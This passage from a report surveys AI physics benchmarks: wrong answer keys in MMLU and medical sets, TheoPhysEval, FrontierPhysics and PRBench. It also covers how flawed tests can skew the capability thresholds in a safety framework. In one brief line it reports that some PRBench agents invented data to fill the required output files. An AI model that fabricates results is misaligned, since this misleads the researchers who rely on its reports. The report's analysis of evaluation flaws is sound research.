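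Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points (63%), but the score fell by only 14 points. Without looking up the answer, the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved a fix.

### Looking for defects where models agree

MMLU is an older multiple-choice test of academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted on 1 December. They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models and found 69 on which all twelve chose the same answer but the key had a different one. Reviewers settled 63 of these, finding that the key was wrong in all 63 and the models' answer was right in 61.

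One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). The answer key incorrectly listed both as falling. Net exports do fall, but GDP stays the same because it measures what a country produces, and an import adds as much to spending as it subtracts from net exports. All twelve models chose this answer.

Because the models agreed on all 69 questions, correcting the keys would raise every score by the same amount, about 1.1 points, and leave the models' ranking unchanged.

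Unanimous disagreement misses many errors. The expert review in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) had corrected 85 of the answer keys in the set, and the new method caught only 34 of those errors. If it catches 40% of errors across all the questions, there would be about 158 errors in total, based on the 63 confirmed cases, or 3% of the questions. That is far below the rates for the harder benchmarks, where checking an answer can take hours.

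Agreement among models doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong either, because models make similar mistakes, so people still have to check the disputed questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both answered a question about an image incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

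A medical audit shows how strongly defects gather among failures. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys of 612 questions without knowing how twelve other models had answered. A second AI reviewer had instructions to defend each key. The objections that survived were spread as follows:

| How the twelve models did | Questions | Keys with a sustained objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
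| All wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All right | 60 | 0 (0%) |

Only 19 of the 65 answer keys in the first row were wrong or outdated. The other 46 were for questions that were ambiguous or had another defensible answer. Removing every question with a sustained objection raised each model's score by 2 to 3 points and barely changed the models' ranking.

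The last row suggests that questions every model passes are mostly sound, which would also apply to the 252 questions that the Yale reviewers never saw. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an AI auditor will rarely reject an answer that twelve AI models gave. Human specialists found defects in many CMT-Benchmark questions that models had passed.

### Why defects dominate as models improve

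Suppose a test has 100 questions and 10 of them have wrong keys. A model that solves half of the sound questions fails 45 of those 90 and all 10 of the others, so the keys cause 10 of its 55 rejections. A model that solves 99% of the sound questions fails about one of them, and the keys cause 10 of its 11 rejections. In general, if $d$ is the share of wrong keys and $a$ is the model's accuracy on sound questions,

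$$\text{share of rejections caused by wrong keys}=\frac{d}{d+(1-d)(1-a)}$$

For $d=10\%$ this gives:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Measured score | Rejections caused by wrong keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45.0% | 18% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 36% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 53% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |

The calculation assumes that the grader is perfect and that models never get credit on questions with a wrong key, though they sometimes do. If they got credit on 4 of the 10 bad questions, the shares in the first and last rows would be 12% and 87%, and the trend would be the same.

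These audits also found that corrections eliminated a larger share of failures for models that did better on the benchmark. On SciCode's subproblems, corrections eliminated 96% of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures and 68% of the weaker GLM-5.2's. Models from early 2026 mostly failed Humanity's Last Exam even after it was corrected, and the corrections eliminated 11% to 15% of their failures.

So a small share of model errors among rejections, such as 12 in 250, partly reflects how strong the model is.

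The formula also helps explain why corrections often don't change the ranking of models. If every model fails the same defective questions, the defects multiply every score by $1-d$. With 30% of questions defective, a real gap of 10 points appears as 7, but the better model stays ahead. The ranking becomes unreliable when the gaps are small or when some models pass defective questions that others fail.

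### Consequences for training and safety decisions

Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising models for flawed tests can reinforce wrong behaviour and penalise correct reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model answer many questions and adjusts it to make the accepted answers more likely. On a question like the one about the electron's flight time, only a guess could earn a reward. Training on many such questions could lead a model to guess instead of responding that the answer cannot be determined.

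A wrong answer key does less harm if the model never gives the same wrong answer, because all its attempts are then marked wrong and, under many training methods, it learns nothing from the question. Most of the damage comes from wrong keys that a model can sometimes match, so multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions are the riskiest. Ansari and colleagues advise developers to expect some errors in their training data and to use methods that tolerate them.

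OpenAI uses test results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking and managing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI writes that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (the arguments that a model is safe enough to release) and distort research priorities.

Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model scores 80% on a test of a risky skill. If 30% of the tasks reject all correct work, a model that has fully mastered the skill will score 70%, and the developer will never add the safeguards. Leaked answers and lenient tests inflate scores, so they could trigger the safeguards too early. That is usually less dangerous, but it can still direct effort to the wrong problem. OpenAI does not cite a release decision that went wrong for either reason.

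## From set questions to physics research

Ansari and colleagues limit their conclusion to closed-ended questions. They write that high corrected scores do not imply an ability to do physics research from start to finish, and they have some direct evidence for this. They tested GPT-based agents of a kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents did not fully solve any of them and made considerably less progress than on mathematics.

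Their account of this trial is only a few sentences long and omits which problems the agents tried and how long they spent on them. Human experts haven't solved these open problems either, so the agents did no worse than the experts by solving none. The contrast with mathematics is more informative because those problems were also open, although nobody matched the two sets for difficulty.

The News International attributes some of AI's faster progress in mathematics than in physics to formalisation, which turns an argument into code that a computer can verify. An AI agent with such a checker can try many approaches and discard the failures without human help. Physicists have only begun to use formalisation, and it can't establish whether a theory describes the real world.

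Sous expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He thinks interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, a process he calls "very artistic". He says it is "not clear yet" whether AI can do that kind of research. In his own essay, Sous uses the old joke about the physicist who advises a dairy farm and begins by assuming a spherical cow. The skill lies in discarding almost everything about the cow except what matters, and the writer of a closed-ended question has already done that.

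### Fifty unpublished problems

TheoPhysEval tests well-defined problems at research level. Raju, a theorist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 problems from specialists in 11 areas, including fluid flow, particle physics and cosmology. Each answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and not publicly available. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer.

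Some contributors supplied results from their notes that they had never bothered to publish. More often, they changed the parameters of a calculation in one of their recent papers, which let them reuse their own code. Anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the calculation and adapt it. Raju and his colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result by known techniques. The set contains no important open problems, because the team advised contributors to publish those instead.

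One problem concerns the Page time of a black hole, roughly the moment when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. A 2020 paper treated a similar case in five-dimensional spacetime, but the new problem is set in four dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, rewrite its equations and solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations become singular. Raju, who co-wrote the paper, needed about a day.

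The team avoided the problem of equivalent formulas by requiring numerical answers. For example, one contributor's question was about the rate at which axions, hypothetical light particles, turn into photons by scattering off electrons in a solid. The team added numerical values and requested the rate for slow axions with masses of 25 and 15 electronvolts (eV). In this idealised solid, the electrons can absorb energy only in amounts of 16.6 eV. A 25 eV axion can supply that and leave a photon with

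$$E_\gamma = 25 - 16.6 = 8.4\ \text{eV}$$

but a 15 eV axion doesn't have enough energy, so its rate should be zero. A grader can compare two numbers easily, and the solver still has to understand the process to get them.

The team also kept problems that AI models could solve. TheoPhysEval therefore lacks the filter that helped defective questions get into Humanity's Last Exam.

Each agent attempted the set twice, once with web search and once without, and could write and run programs both times. Most problems had a limit of eight hours, and the agents received no hints. The results were:

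| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without it | Cost with web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $180 for both runs |

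GPT-6 Astra scored 98% at a cost of about $2.33 per problem. That score comes from a single run on 50 problems, so its 95% confidence interval is about 89% to nearly 100%, and the lead over Opus 5.5 may be due to chance.

Removing web search made little difference, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Raju and his colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of it. A model may therefore still recall the method for a problem whose answer is unpublished. This hardly matters to a physicist who wants an assistant, since looking up methods is normal, but it makes the score evidence about extending known work rather than finding a new approach. Some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems, so the team can't rule out that answers leaked.

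All five agents failed the same problem, the only one that GPT-6 Astra missed with web search. It gives the solver a curve and asks for a differential equation of a certain type that would produce it, which reverses the usual task of finding the curve from the equation. The intended solution also stretches the terms of the question. The team kept the problem because researchers sometimes have slightly imprecise data and must work out what produced them. Of the problems that the team describes, this one comes closest to Sous's idea of modelling something confusing, but a single trick question is weak evidence that models can't do that kind of modelling.

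### How the score rose to 98%

GPT-6 Astra scored lower before the experts corrected the solutions it had disputed. In a post that Tabarrok quotes, Raju puts the earlier score in the "late eighties", which means 43 or 44 accepted answers out of 50. The final score of 49 implies that five or six reference answers changed.

So specialists had got 10% to 12% of their own problems wrong, and only one of the model's six or seven apparent failures was the model's error. The Yale reviewers had found the same pattern with an older model and other people's questions. The evidence here is better in one respect, because the person who wrote the original answer decided each dispute. That person knew the calculation and had the most reason to defend the answer.

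The accepted answers did not get the same scrutiny. Raju and his colleagues describe going back to the experts only about answers the model seemed to have got wrong. This kind of rechecking can raise a score but not lower it.

The effect is probably small. When the grader accepted an answer, the model and the expert had usually reached the same hard-to-guess number, which two unrelated mistakes would rarely produce. A shared mistake could produce it, for instance if both had taken a wrong formula from the same paper. Three such cases among the 49 would reduce the score to 92%. Asking other specialists to solve ten of the accepted problems, without seeing either answer, would give some idea of how common shared mistakes are.

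After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems whose wording did not fully specify the conventions. The team's answer key allows for each convention the agents used. Specialists found a far higher rate of defects in CritPt, but they searched more thoroughly, solving every question themselves.

### Tests of whole projects

Calculations like the ones in TheoPhysEval come late in a physics project. Raju and his colleagues list the earlier steps as constructing a theory, finding the right questions to ask of it and turning those questions into something calculable. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tries to test more of this sequence.

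Their benchmark, which appeared in November, has 56 tasks that 42 physicists built from their own research in theory, computation and experiment. The original projects took more than 8,000 hours, or about 140 hours per task. An agent receives a short brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, with any necessary data but no method. It has up to ten hours to read the literature, plan and carry out the work, and submit numerical results and a manuscript.

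A program checks the numbers, and GPT-5.6-Sol then reviews the manuscript, the code and the record of the agent's work against criteria that the task's author wrote. Some criteria are essential, and an agent passes only if it meets all of these and the numbers are right. The remaining criteria measure quality. Each has a weight $w_i$ and a mark $s_i$ of 0, 1 or 2, and a run that passes gets the score

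$$S = 100\times\frac{\sum_i w_is_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

A run that does not pass scores zero, however well written the manuscript is.

You and colleagues ran 22 models three times on every task, for 168 runs per configuration. Several of these models also appear in the Yale study or TheoPhysEval:

| Model | Score on set questions | FrontierPhysics: numbers right | FrontierPhysics: passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
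| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% (TheoPhysEval) | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% (TheoPhysEval) | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87.5% (corrected CritPt) | 19.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% (TheoPhysEval) | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% (corrected CritPt) | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% (TheoPhysEval) | 7.7% | 0.0% |

Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate of any model, at 27.4%. GPT-5.6-Sol passed only 12 of its 168 runs. It ran in Codex at Max reasoning effort on both CritPt and FrontierPhysics, so a weaker set-up probably doesn't explain the drop.

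Models that answer set questions well also tend to do better on projects, but a high score on the questions predicts their project pass rate poorly. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved two-thirds of the TheoPhysEval problems but never passed a project.

The manuscripts that passed scored well on the benchmark. Opus 5.5 averaged 26.0 over all its runs, including the zeros, so its passing runs must have averaged about 95. The reviewer gave the physicists' own papers an average of 96.2%, although on a somewhat different selection of criteria.

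### Are the low project scores real?

After the Yale audit, a pass rate of 27% should make readers suspect that the test is faulty. You and colleagues cite that audit and checked for the same problem. The task authors read the GPT-6 Astra runs on their tasks, and a team of physicists checked the task authors' reports. They found that 9 of the model's 143 failed runs at slightly lower reasoning effort should have passed. Correcting those grades raised the pass rate at that effort from 14.9% to 20.2%. After repairs to the faulty tasks, new runs and regrading gave a pass rate of 19.6%.

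By this count, about 6% of the FrontierPhysics rejections were wrong, whereas the Yale reviewers blamed the benchmark or the grader for 95% of theirs. The 6% figure may be too low, because the people judging the failures had written the tasks and may have been reluctant to blame them. But it would have to be far too low for grading to explain most of the failures.

A simpler explanation for the low pass rates is that small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a project of 46 independent steps only about 39% of the time:

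$$0.98^{46}\approx 0.39$$

That is GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the numbers. If this were the full explanation, slightly more reliable models would soon do much better on long projects without any new skill.

The task authors' reports suggest that it is only part of the story. They attributed relatively few failures to wrong calculations or missing knowledge. They blamed a lack of rigour in 48% of the failed runs, poor physical intuition in 34%, weak use of the literature in 27% and a failure to follow instructions in 26%. (One run could have several of these faults.)

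A typical lapse in rigour was circular checking. An agent might leave a factor of two out of an equation, test its program against a solution of the same equation, and carry on with a wrong result because the test succeeded. Other agents overlooked unusual cases, as GPT-5.6-Sol did on some of the set questions. The authors' examples of poor intuition included failing to identify the main source of error in an experiment and repeatedly adjusting the wrong setting when a program malfunctioned.

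These labels depend on hindsight. An author who knows how the project turned out can easily see a different choice as poor intuition, and the author also decides which literature counts as "key". The study also has no figures for other physicists given the same briefs and ten hours. Many would probably fail too, so the pass rates measure how far agents are from finished research, not how they compare with a person under the same conditions.

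### Reproducing published papers

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more help and reported even worse results. It comes from a Peking University team that includes several of the people who made PHYBench. Each of its 30 tasks supplies a published physics paper, and the agent has to write code from scratch to reproduce the paper's numerical results. Experts had first reproduced all of the results.

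The preprint dates from March 2026. Its models were GPT-5.3-Codex, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Minimax 2.7 and GLM-5. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software, scored as follows:

| What the grader assessed | Weight | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the method | 5% | 78% |
| Correctness of the code | 30% | 43% |
| Accuracy of the reproduced data | 60% | 21% |
| Completeness | 5% | 92% |
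| Overall | 100% | 34% |

To count as a full reproduction, a run had to score above 90% in all four categories. Every agent attempted every paper three times, and no run did. The agents usually identified the right method but made mistakes in the formulas or failed to debug their simulations. Some invented data to fill the required files.

This result is out of date as a measure of current ability. GPT-5.6-Sol is newer than all of these models and did well on the repaired version of SciCode, so current models would probably reproduce some of the 30 papers.

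PRBench still helps locate the difficulty. The paper supplies the research question and the method, so the agents didn't need taste or a new idea. In early 2026, they were failing at execution. FrontierPhysics, which studied a much stronger model, mostly attributed its failures to poor judgement and checking. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results are what one would expect if execution had improved faster than judgement.

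### What physicists report

The physicists who spoke to Kagan-Kans in late 2026 agreed that AI had changed how they calculate. Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist, uses it for literature searches and calculations, including some that he says "in the past were maybe too long". Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty TheoPhysEval solutions, now uses GPT-6 Astra to check one of his old papers every day, and the check nearly always produces a comment. OpenAI gives him a free subscription. A Turkish physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his PhD thesis in ten hours, work that had originally taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand.

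Although a thesis is a research project, this case is limited evidence that skill at answering questions carries over to research, because the physicist already knew which calculation was worth a year of work and could recognise the right result.

Raju told Kagan-Kans that there will be no second version of TheoPhysEval, because AI has roughly reached the limit of the well-defined calculations that people can do. The next step is open research, which has no answer key. He and his colleagues find that current agents are not good at changing direction, for example by replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. When agents propose their own problems, they tend to dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The team presents these as impressions it can't quantify, not as a forecast.

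*Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, gives a more hopeful account of a similar weakness. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, stopped pushing Claude towards his own problems and let it look for ones that suited it. The result was BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first many of these connections were technically correct but of little scientific interest, so Schwartz brought in specialists from those fields to judge what was worth finding and steer the work towards questions they cared about.

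Views differ more on what this means for the discipline. Sarah Demers of Yale, who is leading work on an AI policy statement for the American Physical Society, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI does not change what endures in the practice of physics, and that physicists would benefit from spelling out what that is. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) puts physics only 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. It also reports that Raju has stopped taking new PhD students for now. Students have traditionally built intuition by doing calculations, and it is unclear how they will develop it if AI does the calculations.

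### Results since September 2026

The most prominent new results are mostly calculations or proofs. In September, Claude met a challenge from Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist. It computed a nine-loop amplitude in N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theories that describe particle forces. Physicists use amplitudes to calculate the probabilities of the possible outcomes when particles collide. Each further loop adds a finer correction but takes much more work.

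von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, explains that he deliberately chose a problem that was hard to compute. Researchers knew in principle how to solve it, whereas nobody can tell how hard a new idea is to find until someone has found it. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can carry out a research-level calculation that had seemed out of reach, and it was never meant as a test of originality.

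OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory settles the existence half of a famous problem by showing that a type of theory physicists have used for decades has a sound mathematical definition. The other half, known as the mass gap, remains open. According to Huxiu, the proof has passed review, but physicists see it as confirming what they already took for granted. Another Huxiu article, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), reports criticism that OpenAI oversold the result and mentions that Claude solved an open problem about black holes.

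Neither Huxiu nor Raju's team knows of a major physics discovery led by AI. Paper submissions in theoretical high-energy physics did rise by about 30% in a year, while annual growth had never exceeded 8% in the previous 20 years. But one would expect faster calculation alone to increase the number of papers, even if the ideas were no better.

The most ambitious attempt so far is a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum physics. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford posted the theory as an 83-page preprint on 25 November. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model helped with several calculations and proofs over months of work, using about 400 million tokens (units of text). That is more than ten times what it used on all 50 TheoPhysEval problems. Chandrasekaran also works for OpenAI. Physicists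 disagree about whether the theory is sound.

Physicists may not be able to settle questions about quantum gravity by experiment soon. A computer can check a proof, but observing quantum effects of gravity would take machines far beyond current technology. A model could produce many consistent theories that are impossible to test, and physicists would have to choose among them by judgement.

Laboratory experiments can supply the missing check. Logan Wright, another Yale physicist, wants to build experiments in which machines control every input and output, and then hand those controls to an AI model. In one, Claude chooses the shapes of laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom and collects the data, which can complete a week's worth of human work in a night. The atom's response shows whether a choice was good, as a reference answer does for a set question, but people still chose the atom, the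 laser and what to measure.
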